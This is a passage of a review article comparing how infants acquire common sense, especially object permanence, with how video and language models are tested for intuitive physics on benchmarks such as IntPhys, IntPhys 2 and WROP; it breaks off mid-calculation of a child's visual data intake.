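# Machine common sense and what children learn: evidence from infant tests, perception and driving

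## What common sense is, and what would make a difference fundamental

Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations that nearly everyone has and uses without formal teaching. Psychologists study how children acquire it, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried since the 1950s to give it to machines. Today's AI systems learn from text, images, video and recordings of driving. Researchers disagree about whether these systems have acquired something comparable, and the question matters in practice now that some of them drive cars on public roads.

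Take a simple case. A ball rolls out between two parked cars into a residential street. A driver coming along brakes, although the road is empty, because a child may be about to run after the ball. To do this the driver has to know quite a lot:

- Balls don't set themselves rolling, so somebody probably threw, kicked or dropped this one.
- A person behind a parked car is still there, and may still be moving, while the car hides them.
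- Children want their ball back, and a child running after one doesn't look out for traffic.
- People live on this street and children play in it. (On a motorway the same ball more likely fell off a truck, and the driver has more reason to worry about the car behind.)
- A car needs some distance to stop, while braking for nothing costs a few seconds.

A driving instructor can take nearly all of this for granted in a seventeen-year-old pupil. The remark about the motorway involves contextual understanding, which means interpreting what one sees or hears based on place, purpose and other people's aims. The same ball obeys the same physics on both roads, but it is a sign of different things on each.

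The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers can match adults at intelligence tests or checkers far more easily than they can match one-year-olds at perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. One early attempt to supply the missing knowledge was the Cyc project, which began in 1984. Its staff spent decades entering everyday facts by hand as logical statements.

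Current systems acquire what common sense they have differently from children. Their training starts with pretraining, a general stage in which a model learns to predict parts of a large body of data. A language model, which is in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, is pretrained on text. A program cuts the text into short pieces and feeds a sequence of them to the model, which gives a probability to every piece that might come next. If the model gave the actual next piece probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is 0 for *p* = 1, about 0.7 for *p* = 1/2, and about 4.6 for *p* = 1/100. The program shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then repeats the process with more text. With video, the model may predict a missing patch of the picture or a later frame. With driving data, it may predict where other road users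 will be in a few seconds.

A model that has learned, without being told, that hidden things persist and that children chase balls gets a lower penalty on a sentence like "The ball rolled into the street and a child ran after it". Training therefore favors learning such regularities, or learning something else that works equally well on the training data. Most of the disagreement is about the second possibility.

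### Four things the question can mean

People who disagree about whether machines have common sense are often answering different questions. They may be asking whether a model has the knowledge a person has (content), such as that a ball is often a sign that a child is nearby. They may be asking whether the model acquired that knowledge in anything like the way a child does (origin). They may be asking how the system represents the knowledge, and whether it can use it when it has to act or only when someone asks (form and use). Or they may be asking whether the knowledge holds in unfamiliar situations (reach), or whether the model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it.

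A yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Suppose two visitors to a town know the same thing, in the sense that either can tell you the route from the station to their hotel. One learned it by walking and the other from a printed sheet, but this doesn't tell you how each remembers it. Someone can walk a route ten times and remember only a series of turns, or get a decent idea of the street plan from a sheet of paper. On an ordinary day both visitors arrive. Then the council closes a street, and the visitor who remembers only the turns is lost. Asking them beforehand for directions, or how they had learned the way, would not have revealed this difference. Even the visitor who knows the street plan may get lost a mile further on, outside the area it covers.

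The best candidate for a fundamental difference is one in form or reach that persists as scores improve. For example, a system might answer every question about hidden pedestrians correctly and still drive as if a pedestrian who has gone out of view no longer existed. A gap in content is probably not fundamental, since more data may close it. The difference in origin is there from the start and undisputed, since infants learn by handling objects and language models do not, but it matters here only if it affects how the knowledge works.

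### What infants expect of hidden objects

Comparing models with children requires knowing what children understand, and psychologists disagree about that. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that babies take most of their first year to acquire object permanence, the expectation that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. Before about nine months, a baby who watches someone cover a toy with a cloth will not lift the cloth, even though the baby can lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget wrote that for such a baby the object is "a mere image which reenters the void as soon as it vanishes".

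A baby younger than about nine months might know where a hidden toy is but fail to lift the cloth covering it, because babies that age can't yet do one thing in order to be able to do another. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, avoided this problem by using a test that only required babies to look.

Their apparatus was a small stage with a wooden screen hinged to the floor like a drawbridge. Twenty-one infants, a little under five and a half months old on average, watched the screen swing through 180 degrees and back until their looking time over three consecutive trials fell to half of what it had been on the first three. This took about seven trials. The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen and showed the infants two events. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped when it reached the box at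 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen rose, hid the box and continued through the full 180 degrees, then swung back to reveal the box still standing in the same place. The experimenters produced this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical stage without a box. A change of lighting switched the infant's view from one stage to the other.

Novelty alone should have produced the opposite result. The infants had just grown tired of the 180-degree swing, and the 120-degree swing was new, so an infant who ignored the box should have looked longer at the 120-degree swing, which was the possible event. The infants instead looked longer at the impossible event, the 180-degree swing, on all three pairs of trials. When the experimenters tested 22 other infants with the box to one side, out of the screen's path, the overall preference for the 180-degree swing disappeared.

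This kind of test, which compares infants' reactions to a possible event and a matched impossible one, is called a violation-of-expectation test. Longer looking is treated as surprise on the assumption, stated explicitly by Baillargeon and colleagues, that infants look longer at what is new or surprising. On that assumption, the infants looked longer because something surprised them. The swing itself was familiar, so the surprise must have come from its passing through the box. That would surprise only someone who thought the box was still there and solid.

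Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, then tested younger babies. At four and a half months, infants looked for an average of 29.2 seconds at the impossible event and 17.7 at the possible one, while infants who saw the same two swings without any box looked for about 15 and 16 seconds. A group between three and a half and four months old showed no difference overall, but one appeared when she separated the infants who had lost interest in the first phase quickly from those who had not. The nine quick ones looked for 23.8 seconds at the impossible event and 14.7 at the possible one, while the eleven slow ones showed no reliable preference. Because splitting a sample after seeing the data can easily produce false findings, she repeated the experiment with 24 new infants and a Mr. Potato Head in place of the box, and found the same pattern.

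The usual figure of about three and a half months for the first signs of object permanence comes from the quicker half of two small groups in these experiments. A later review by Baillargeon reports signs at two and a half months, though the knowledge it describes at that age is crude. Infants expect an object to be hidden when it is behind something and visible otherwise, but they are poor at working out when it should disappear.

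Such expectations about how objects move, support, block and hide one another are called intuitive physics. Researchers also credit infants with some understanding of people. Stahl and Feigenson (2017), in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, list findings that infants look longer when someone switches goals, acts irrationally, or appears to know about events they did not witness. If those results hold, infants have the basics of the driver's reasoning about the ball, which involves both a hidden child and what that child wants, long before anyone could explain it to them in words.

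### Does longer looking mean surprise?

Not everyone accepts the backward reasoning. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, attacked the step that sets novelty aside. Babies don't always prefer what is new. A baby who has not finished taking in a sight tends to go on looking at it, and turns to new things only afterwards. They wrote looking time as a sum:

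looking time = $L \pm C_S \pm C_B \pm P$

Here $L$ is the general level of looking, $C_S$ the effect of a change in the screen's swing since the first phase, $C_B$ the effect of a change in whether a box is present, and $P$ the effect of impossibility. Each effect is added when the change or impossibility is present and subtracted when it is absent. In the 1985 experiment, the infants had got used to the 180-degree swing with no box. Looking is therefore $L - C_S + C_B + P$ for the impossible event and $L + C_S + C_B - P$ for the possible event, a difference of $2P - 2C_S$. This difference is positive if impossibility surprises the infants ($P > 0$), but it is also positive if they know nothing about boxes and merely still prefer the familiar swing ($C_S < 0$).

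To tell these apart, Bogartz and colleagues familiarized 36 infants with one of three events, 12 infants per event, and then tested every infant on four events. Adding $P$ to the model explained almost nothing more. The 12 infants who went through the original sequence even showed the reverse pattern, looking longer at the possible event (18.7 seconds) than at the impossible one (13.9 seconds), though the difference was not statistically reliable.

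The best reply is the control group without a box that Baillargeon had already reported. If a preference for the familiar swing caused the effect, those infants should have shown it too, and they didn't. But the groups on both sides of this argument had about a dozen infants each, and infants evidently differ in whether they prefer the familiar or the new, so neither result is strong evidence.

Later work with other measures hasn't settled the matter. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, compared six-month-olds' reactions to a plainly new object and to an object that the experimenters had secretly swapped. Looking time went up equally in the two cases. How much the infants looked at other people did distinguish them. Some researchers now measure the pupil of the eye, which widens with surprise. *Pupillometric VoE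 paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded* objects, as the title of one such study puts it, and Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, who had registered their plan in advance, found just that in 21 infants of nine to ten months. (Twenty-one is not many, and a pupil that doesn't widen is weak evidence that the infant expected nothing.)

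Paulus (2022) argues that infant psychology should abandon the violation-of-expectation method because it depends on too many questionable assumptions. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, defend it against the standard criticisms. Large replications across many laboratories have not supported some classic infant findings. *ManyBabies 3* lists three recent projects with that outcome, including itself. None of the three was about hidden objects, but they are a reason to be cautious about any single infant result.

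The most awkward evidence comes from older children. In *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) made a search game from a situation in which four-month-olds look longer at the impossible outcome. Two-year-olds watched three times as a ball dropped behind a screen and landed on the floor. The experimenter then inserted a solid shelf in full view, placed one cup on it and another below, and put the screen back. After dropping the ball again, the experimenter removed the screen and asked the child to find the ball. It could only be in the upper cup, but just 12 of the 30 children reached for that cup.

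When other children had to guess, with no falling ball to go by, 25 of 30 reached for the upper cup, probably because it was easier to get at. Many of the children who failed therefore went against this preference to search where the ball had been before, even though it could not have got there this time. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes a similar mistake in nine-month-olds, who often keep searching for a toy where they first found it after watching someone hide it elsewhere. By two and a half, 14 of 15 children chose the correct cup.

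Difficulty putting two actions together could explain why younger infants failed Piaget's test, but two-year-olds have no such difficulty. Perhaps infants never had knowledge of solid objects, and researchers misread the looking times. Or perhaps their knowledge lets them notice that a finished event looks wrong but not work out in advance where the ball will be. *Representation of Objects and Events* points toward the second explanation, suggesting that different task demands may resolve the conflict. This explanation also seems more likely because it accounts for both sets of results without having to explain away many looking experiments, of which the drawbridge is only one. If it is right, even healthy two-year-olds can have knowledge that they are unable to use in some tasks. Researchers have since given video models tests like those used with infants, and a pass likewise doesn't show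 whether a model can use the knowledge being tested.

### Where it comes from

The core knowledge hypothesis, which Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey did much to develop, is that infants have innate or very early systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. Hood and colleagues describe the core knowledge of objects as cohesion (objects keep their boundaries as they move), continuity (they travel along unbroken paths) and solidity (two objects can't be in the same place at once). Children may have to learn that unsupported objects fall, which may not be part of the core.

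The best argument for this view is how early these expectations appear. Stahl and Feigenson note that some are sometimes visible in newborns, and a learner presumably needs some way of dividing a scene into objects before it can learn anything about objects. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contrasted people with machines in a talk that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (2025). He said that people start out intelligent at simple things and build on that, while today's AI "can start very dumb and become very smart".

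*Early knowledge of object motion* makes a stronger claim, that later learning surrounds the core and never replaces it. This seems less secure, because people have given up many central beliefs in the history of science, as the paper acknowledges. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, also found that people set core principles aside after seeing a little counterevidence on a screen. That doesn't show that the principles are learned, since people also readily accept that a cartoon character can run on air.

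Piaget's successors think that a general ability to learn from experience is enough, as do the connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units that learn by adjusting their connections. This view is supported by the fact that the knowledge seems to arrive piecemeal, as learned knowledge does. The crude rule of the two-and-a-half-month-old improves over the following months. An infant's representation of a hidden object might likewise start out weak, strong enough to keep the infant looking but not to guide a reach, which would also explain some of the gap between looking and searching. How weak it is remains debatable, since five-month-olds have succeeded on a test with a hidden object after a delay of three or four minutes. Baillargeon herself left the question open in 1987. She wrote that infants might be born with the belief that objects last, or with a learning mechanism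 that acquires this belief from a limited set of observations, such as the sight of their own hands passing in front of things.

Pretrained models bear on this account more directly than on its rivals. If a network with no built-in notion of an object acquires object permanence from video alone, general learning can in principle produce it. Children may still acquire it differently, and a model may need far more video than a child ever sees. Partly for that reason, some researchers train models on recordings made from a child's point of view.

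Alison Gopnik and Laura Schulz emphasize what children do. Gopnik compares the child to a scientist, who holds a theory and revises it when evidence contradicts it. Scientists also experiment, and the comparison is strong because acting provides evidence that watching alone doesn't. Someone who only sees that the light comes on whenever a parent walks into the room can't tell whether the parent's arrival or the switch on the wall causes it. A toddler who can reach the switch can soon find out by flipping it.

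Infants do seem to look for evidence of this sort. *Dogs’ expectations about occlusion events* summarises an earlier experiment by Stahl and Feigenson in which eleven-month-olds saw an object appear to break the rules of support, solidity or continuity. These infants then explored the object more than other infants explored one that had behaved normally, and they were more likely to learn something new about it. General excitement could produce some of this, but Perez and Feigenson (2022) argue in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations* that the infants are looking for an explanation.

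At the symposium where Tenenbaum spoke, Schulz emphasized how children interact with other people, by asking questions, interpreting gestures and adjusting what they say to what others know. She also said children need very little data compared with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. She likened the amount of data used to train GPT-4 to the population of Tokyo, and the amount a child gets to the number of people in the room.

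This account doesn't fit the youngest babies well. At three and a half months they hardly reach for anything, so acting on things can't be the main source of what they expect of hidden objects, though it may well be the source of much that comes later. The three accounts could also each explain part of what a driver knows. The knowledge that a child may follow a ball into the road is surely not innate, but a child could begin with a few expectations about objects, refine them by watching, and learn about streets, schools and what other people do by trying things and asking questions.

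During pretraining, a language model gets a good deal of teaching secondhand, because text is full of people explaining things to one another. But it doesn't get to experiment, since it learns by predicting a record in which somebody else decided what to try next.

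## Video models given the tests used on infants

Models that learn from video resemble young infants more closely than language models do, because a three-month-old baby can do little with objects except watch them. Researchers can give these models almost the same test they give infants, measuring prediction error instead of looking time. If a model has learned that hidden objects still exist, its error should be larger when a hidden object fails to reappear.

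### How a model gets a surprise score

Much of this work uses V-JEPA, a video model developed at Meta. (The name is short for video joint embedding predictive architecture.) It consists mainly of two neural networks. The encoder turns a clip into a representation, which is a list of numbers for each small patch of the picture. The predictor takes the representation of a clip with large parts blanked out, and computes from it what the representation of the missing parts should be. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, write the quantity that training reduces roughly as

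$$\lVert\, p(f(V_{\text{visible}})) - \bar{f}(V_{\text{missing}}) \,\rVert_1$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $p$ the predictor, and $\bar{f}$ a copy of the encoder that follows it slowly, as a running average. The double bars mean that one subtracts the two lists number by number, ignores the signs and adds up the results. (Without the slow copy, training could more easily bring the penalty to zero by giving every clip the same representation, which would be useless.)

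Other models predict the missing pixels themselves, so they are penalized for getting unpredictable details wrong, such as how each leaf on a tree flutters. V-JEPA's encoder can leave out those details and keep whatever helps predict the rest of the clip, which should include the fact that objects continue to exist.

To test V-JEPA, researchers leave its numbers as they are after pretraining. They give it the opening frames of a short window, usually 16 frames or about two seconds, and the predictor computes a representation of the frames to come. The encoder then processes the frames that really came. The distance between predicted and observed representation is the surprise at that moment:

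$$S_t = \lVert\, p(f(V_{\text{seen}})) - \bar{f}(V_{\text{next}}) \,\rVert_1$$

The window then moves on by two frames and the calculation repeats. The average over all windows is the surprise score of the video.

Suppose two videos are identical until a ball rolls behind a screen. The ball comes out the other side in the first video but not in the second. Say the distances in three successive windows are 0.55, 0.56 and 0.57 for the first video, which average 0.56, and 0.55, 0.56 and 0.60 for the second, which average 0.57. The model gets a point because the impossible video has the higher average. These distances are invented, but the gap is realistic. When Garrido and colleagues tested object permanence on IntPhys, a set of simulated videos, the average was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, so the violation raised the error by only one or two percent.

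Exactly one video in each pair is impossible, so random guessing would be right half the time, as would a model whose error had nothing to do with physics. An empty floor is probably easier to predict than a moving ball, and a model affected only by that difference would get every vanishing ball wrong and every ball that appears from nowhere right. IntPhys contains matched videos of both kinds, so such a model would score 50% overall. Garrido and colleagues also ran the test on untrained networks with random weights. These scored between 51% and 52% on IntPhys, which suggests that simple visual differences between the videos reveal little about which one is impossible.

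### High scores on simple scenes

V-JEPA chose correctly in 98% of the IntPhys pairs. It did much less well on two other sets, with 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers ten physical properties, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which consists of real filmed scenes. Even so, it was the only model to do significantly better than untrained networks on all three. A model that predicts pixels, VideoMAEv2, barely beat them. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two vision-language models of 2024, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. (Garrido and colleagues simply asked these two which video was impossible.)

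An average over properties hides a good deal, so Garrido and colleagues also compared five trained V-JEPA networks with 20 untrained ones on each property separately. Object permanence held up everywhere:

| Property and test set | Trained V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence, IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Object permanence, GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Object permanence, InfLevel-lab | 72.1% | 52.5% |
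| Support, GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Inertia, GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

Untrained networks have learned nothing about support, so their score of 58.4% means that some GRASP videos contain visual cues that give away the answer. Training did not significantly improve scores on color constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab.

The InfLevel-lab failures mean little, because in those two tests an earlier clip shows what the objects are like, and V-JEPA, which processes three or four seconds at a time, cannot carry that information over. Its failure on solidity in GRASP is more informative. In the drawbridge experiment, five-month-olds looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through a solid box, but V-JEPA did no better than a random network on this kind of event. Garrido and colleagues suggest that objects seldom collide in the training videos, or that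 the model gets too few frames per second to follow a collision. They also raise the possibility that a learner has to handle objects to learn how they interact, which is close to what Gopnik and Schulz say about children.

V-JEPA needed little variety in its training videos. When Garrido and colleagues retrained it on 128 hours of instructional videos, fewer hours than a three-month-old has been awake, it still chose correctly in more than 70% of pairs on every IntPhys property. But they kept the amount of computation fixed, so the model repeated those 128 hours until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. The kind of video mattered more than the amount, since training only on short clips of actions such as throwing or uncovering something left the model close to chance.

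Garrido and colleagues conclude that understanding intuitive physics does not require hardwired core knowledge. Their argument is good for object permanence, since V-JEPA learned to distinguish vanishing balls from ordinary ones without a built-in notion of an object. But core knowledge is also supposed to include solidity, which V-JEPA had not measurably learned, so its success on object permanence can't show that solidity is learnable from video.

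The scoring on GRASP and InfLevel-lab may also have been generous. V-JEPA's score depends on how many frames it receives before it has to predict, and Garrido and colleagues picked the number that worked best for each property. They point out that infants aren't told which property is being tested. When they used one number throughout, the scores fell somewhat but stayed above chance. The IntPhys result did not depend on this choice. A separate team found a similar pattern in *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), where a model it trained using V-JEPA 2, the next version, scored 96.9% on IntPhys, 53.0% on GRASP and 57.4% on InfLevel-lab.

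### IntPhys 2

With IntPhys nearly solved, several of the same researchers built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). Its 1,416 videos, each about ten seconds long, were made with software used for many video games and have realistic light, shadows and backgrounds. Every scene hides something for a time, generally longer than in the older sets. In some scenes an obstacle hides it, and in others the camera turns away and comes back.

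Like IntPhys, the new test comes in sets of four videos. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path. Two of the videos have a brick in the way, and the ball either bounces off it, which is possible, or passes straight through, which isn't. The other two have no brick, and the ball either rolls straight on, which is possible, or swerves as if it had hit something, which isn't. A model whose error rises whenever a ball changes direction will get one pair right and the other wrong, so a model can score above 50% only if its predictions depend on whether the brick is there.

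People find this easy. Three people rated each video on a four-point scale of plausibility, after seeing ten ordinary videos to get used to the style, and the majority was right 96.4% of the time on the main set. The models were not:

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
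| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |

Random guessing on the main set's 506 pairs would score between about 46% and 54% nineteen times out of twenty, so V-JEPA's 53.8% is consistent with guessing. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is a little above that range, but Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run, which raises the scores. On a held-out set, which they ran only once, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%.

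V-JEPA's fall from 98% to near chance shows that its success on IntPhys, though real, did not reflect a general expectation that objects persist, or at least not one it can apply in every setting. A person who understands that a ball still exists behind a screen doesn't lose that understanding when the wall behind it gets a brick texture.

V-JEPA may still have learned something about hidden objects. It may fail because an object stays out of sight for longer than the model's window lasts, so the prediction can't depend on the frames that showed it. Other errors may also mask the effect of a violation. A violation added one or two percent to the error in plain scenes with a fixed camera, and a camera that swings around presumably adds errors across the whole picture.

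The detailed scores help a little in choosing between these explanations. If visual clutter were the main problem, models should do better on the easy part of IntPhys 2, which has simple surroundings and brightly colored shapes. V-JEPA got 52% there and 57% on the hard part, and V-JEPA 2 got 54% and 59%. The models also didn't do consistently better with a fixed camera. The subsets are small and the figures rough, but they suggest that clutter and camera movement don't fully explain the failures, which makes limited memory a more likely cause. That would still be a serious limitation, because object permanence is of little use to a child who forgets within two seconds that there was a person behind the van.

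### Newer scores, and what is inside the models

Bordes and colleagues tested models available in the first half of 2025. Vision-language models have improved a great deal since then, so the 55.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash is a poor guide to what current ones can do. In 2026, several groups published new IntPhys 2 results for models that predict or generate video. Most of these results came from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal representations, using the right answers as labels. A probe tests whether the representations contain the relevant information, even if the model doesn't use it.

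On the original IntPhys the information is plainly there. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, probed V-JEPA 2 layer by layer. Accuracy stayed near 50% for the first third of the encoder, jumped to between 85% and 95%, and then declined toward the output. Information about the direction in which things move became readable at the same depth. In a physics engine, the program that computes motion in a video game, direction would be one of the quantities from which everything else follows. In V-JEPA 2 the two kinds of information occupied almost entirely separate parts of the representation, even though both relied on the same local processing. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model has no compact set of physical quantities that it reuses from task to task. (Psychologists disagree about whether people have one.)

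Probes recover only a little of this information on IntPhys 2. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports probe accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% for each of the four properties tested, both in video generators and in encoders such as V-JEPA 2. If V-JEPA 2 represented the hidden objects well and its score fell only because the surprise measure missed this, a probe should have done much better. A more elaborate probe in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reached 78.4% with V-JEPA 2 and 60.8% with the newer V-JEPA 2.1. But the V-JEPA 2 score dropped to about 18% when the probe had only a single frame. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50%, so the scoring must be stricter than usual, which makes these figures hard to compare with the others.

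The highest figure so far is 93.3%, close to the human score, and it comes from models trained only on still images. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) fed the videos frame by frame to four of these image encoders. The encoder represents each frame as a point, and the video becomes a path through those points. Objects that vanish or jump tend to make the path more jagged, so the method labels the video with the more jagged path as the impossible one.

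Individually, the four encoders scored between 58.8% and 61.7%. A majority vote reached 77.5%, and the 93.3% score came from following whichever encoder gave the strongest signal on each pair. If four encoders were each right 60% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 65% of the time. At least one of the four would be right 97% of the time, so a score above 90% is possible, but only if the strongest signal nearly always comes from an encoder that is right. That would be remarkable for encoders that are so inaccurate individually, and another group should repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

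Internò and colleagues don't claim that these encoders represent physics. A video played backwards traces the same path as the original and gets the same score, even if it shows shards assembling into a cup that leaps onto a table. If the 77.5% holds up, a system can do well on IntPhys 2 without any expectation about what comes next, so a high score will not be enough to show that a model understands hidden objects.

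### What prediction error responds to

Prediction error may be large because something impossible happened, or because the scene contains a lot of motion or unusual colors. Bogartz and colleagues raised the same problem with looking time.

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models*, separated physics from motion with a setup much like the ball and the brick. (A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, sometimes in response to an action.) They rendered a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at platform height or fell through. Each motion was therefore possible in one setting and impossible in the other. They made 256 versions of the scene, and V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames.

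The error was larger when the sphere stopped, both over the opening, where stopping was impossible, and on the platform, where it was possible. Hristov and colleagues also tried classifying every video above a fixed error cutoff as impossible. This wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the sphere came to rest on the platform.

Prediction error could still be a good measure of surprise despite this result. V-JEPA 2 may predict that the sphere will keep falling whether or not there is a platform. If so, the measure correctly shows that the model hasn't learned that solid objects can't pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues found the same for the earlier V-JEPA.

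Their other checks are harder to explain away. They took ordinary clips of objects interacting and replaced each with a single repeated frame. An unchanging picture should be easy to predict, yet the average error went up. It went down when they shifted the colors or darkened the picture throughout a clip, which changes nothing physical. In these checks, unlike in the sphere test, the encoder processed the whole clip before the predictor ran, so the results don't carry over exactly to that test. Frozen clips are presumably rare in training videos, and the error may partly reflect how unfamiliar a clip looks. Tests on infants have the same problem, since an infant may stare at something merely because it is odd.

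Researchers still use the measure. *LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, introduces a small world model and presents the rise in its error when an object suddenly jumps to another place as evidence of physical understanding. Hristov and colleagues tested this model and two others that take actions into account. Giving a model the wrong action raised its error, as it should if the model has learned what actions do, but so did changing colors.

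Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, looked at where in the picture the error arises. A model that is surprised by a vanished ball should make its extra error at the spot where the ball ought to be, when it ought to be there. They marked those patches and frames by comparing the outlines of the objects in the two videos, and computed one score from the marked patches alone and another from the whole picture. For one early version of a V-JEPA model trained on head-camera video from young children, the results over 150 pairs were:

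- 47 pairs right by both scores
- 24 pairs right by the local score only
- 19 pairs right by the whole-picture score only
- 60 pairs wrong by both

The two scores therefore disagreed on 28.7% of the pairs. Frequent disagreement is to be expected when a model is guessing, and this version was right on fewer than half the pairs by either score. By the end of training, the scores agreed on about 89% of the pairs.

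The results are more worrying for a second model, trained on a different collection of head-camera video. On videos about continuity (objects moving along unbroken paths), it got about 80% by the whole-picture score but 54% by the local one. Most of its apparent success came from parts of the picture where nothing impossible was happening. The larger V-JEPA, trained on about two million ordinary videos, did better by the local score, with about 73% compared with 68% for the whole picture. So the usual score can overstate or understate how well a model does, and a researcher can't tell which without checking where in the picture the score comes from.

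In one IntPhys example, the error at the marked spot was larger for the possible video in three of the four models. Xu and Cai suspect this is because a moving object was there in the possible video but not in the impossible one, though they say this needs testing. If they are right, this is another example of the empty-floor problem. Balanced sets of four keep that problem from raising the average, but it can still determine the result for individual pairs.

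Prediction error can still be useful, however. Internò and colleagues report a comparison in which a video generator, MAGI-1, continued 198 filmed scenes, with 16 attempts at each. The benchmark scores a continuation by how well its motion matches what happened. Without selection, the generator scored 50.0. Choosing the attempt with the smallest V-JEPA 2 error raised the score to 62.3, while perfect selection would have given 72.9. An error that responded only to color and clutter would be unlikely to raise the score this much. The error seems to contain some information about physics mixed with much else, which is enough for choosing among 16 similar clips but not for declaring one clip impossible.

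### Asking a model to produce the ball

A generator such as MAGI-1 has to show what happens next, while V-JEPA's test only requires a larger prediction error for the physically impossible video in a finished pair. The generator's task is closer to the search game with the shelf and the two cups, which most two-year-olds failed. Generators fail too, producing videos in which objects go behind something and come out in an impossible place, or pass through solid barriers without slowing down.

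Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, built a test for this called WROP, short for World Reasoning with Object Permanence. It rests on 150 small programs, each of which can produce thousands of variations on one animated scene by changing such things as the number of objects, their speed, the lighting and the colors. Ninety of the programs concern object permanence:

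- An object moves behind a screen and has to come out on the other side, with the same shape, size and direction.
- A screen moves across several objects at rest, and they all have to be there in the same arrangement when it moves away.
- An object goes into a container, the container moves or trades places with another, and the object has to be in the right one when it opens.

The other sixty scenes concern solidity. In these, an object meets a barrier with a gap that is either too small or large enough for it to pass through, loses its support and falls, or hits other objects. Zhang and colleagues based many of these scenes on infant research, and named two of the groups after Baillargeon.

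Each video lasts five seconds. The model gets the first half and a short text description, and has to generate the second half. The first half ends just before the important event. In one scene, two marked boxes close over two different objects. By the halfway point the boxes have crossed, and the model has to finish swapping them and open them. A model that places the objects only by their original positions will put the wrong object in each box.

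The exam has 300 questions, two from each program. Twenty people judged the answers of 14 models by comparing them in pairs, without knowing which model had made which. Zhang and colleagues didn't use a vision-language model as the judge, because such models make mistakes about exactly these matters. They turned the judgments into ratings on the Elo scale, best known from chess, on which a difference of $d$ points means that the higher-rated side should win a comparison with probability

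$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Two commercial systems that use the first half of a video as reference material for a new one tied for first place at about 1,724. PWM-WROP, a 16-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues had trained further on 1.5 million WROP videos, came third at 1,680. The 44-point difference means that raters would prefer either leader to PWM-WROP in about 56 of 100 comparisons. PWM-WROP also ranked first among the four models that directly continue a given video. Its videos were only 320 by 192 pixels, while its competitors' were far sharper, and sharpness probably impresses raters even when the question is about physics.

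Targeted training therefore seems to help, at least with scenes like those in the training set. However, the ratings only rank the models against one another and don't show how often an object ended up where it should. More importantly, the same 150 programs produced both the training videos and the test, so PWM-WROP had trained on 10,000 versions of every kind of scene in the test. It should do well on those scenes, but V-JEPA's drop in performance from IntPhys to IntPhys 2 is a reason not to assume that the skill carries over to others. Training the model on 100 of the programs and testing it on the other 50 would be a much better way to find out whether it had learned that objects persist.

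## Models trained on what children see and hear

Babies learn about hidden objects from ordinary days at home, not from 10,000 versions of the same animation. Some researchers now train models on recordings of such days from small cameras that children wore on their heads. If a model learns some common sense from these recordings, children may not need to be born with it. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may be unsuitable, the recordings may be too short, or children may learn from something that a camera doesn't pick up.

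### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed the approach behind V-JEPA. He often argues that a small child has taken in at least as much data as a large language model. LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, a set of lecture slides, calculates the child's share as follows:

- A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, or about eleven hours a day. That is 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds.
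- The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibers between them, and each carries about 1 byte per second. Together they carry about 2 megabytes per second.
- Multiplying the two gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or 110 terabytes.

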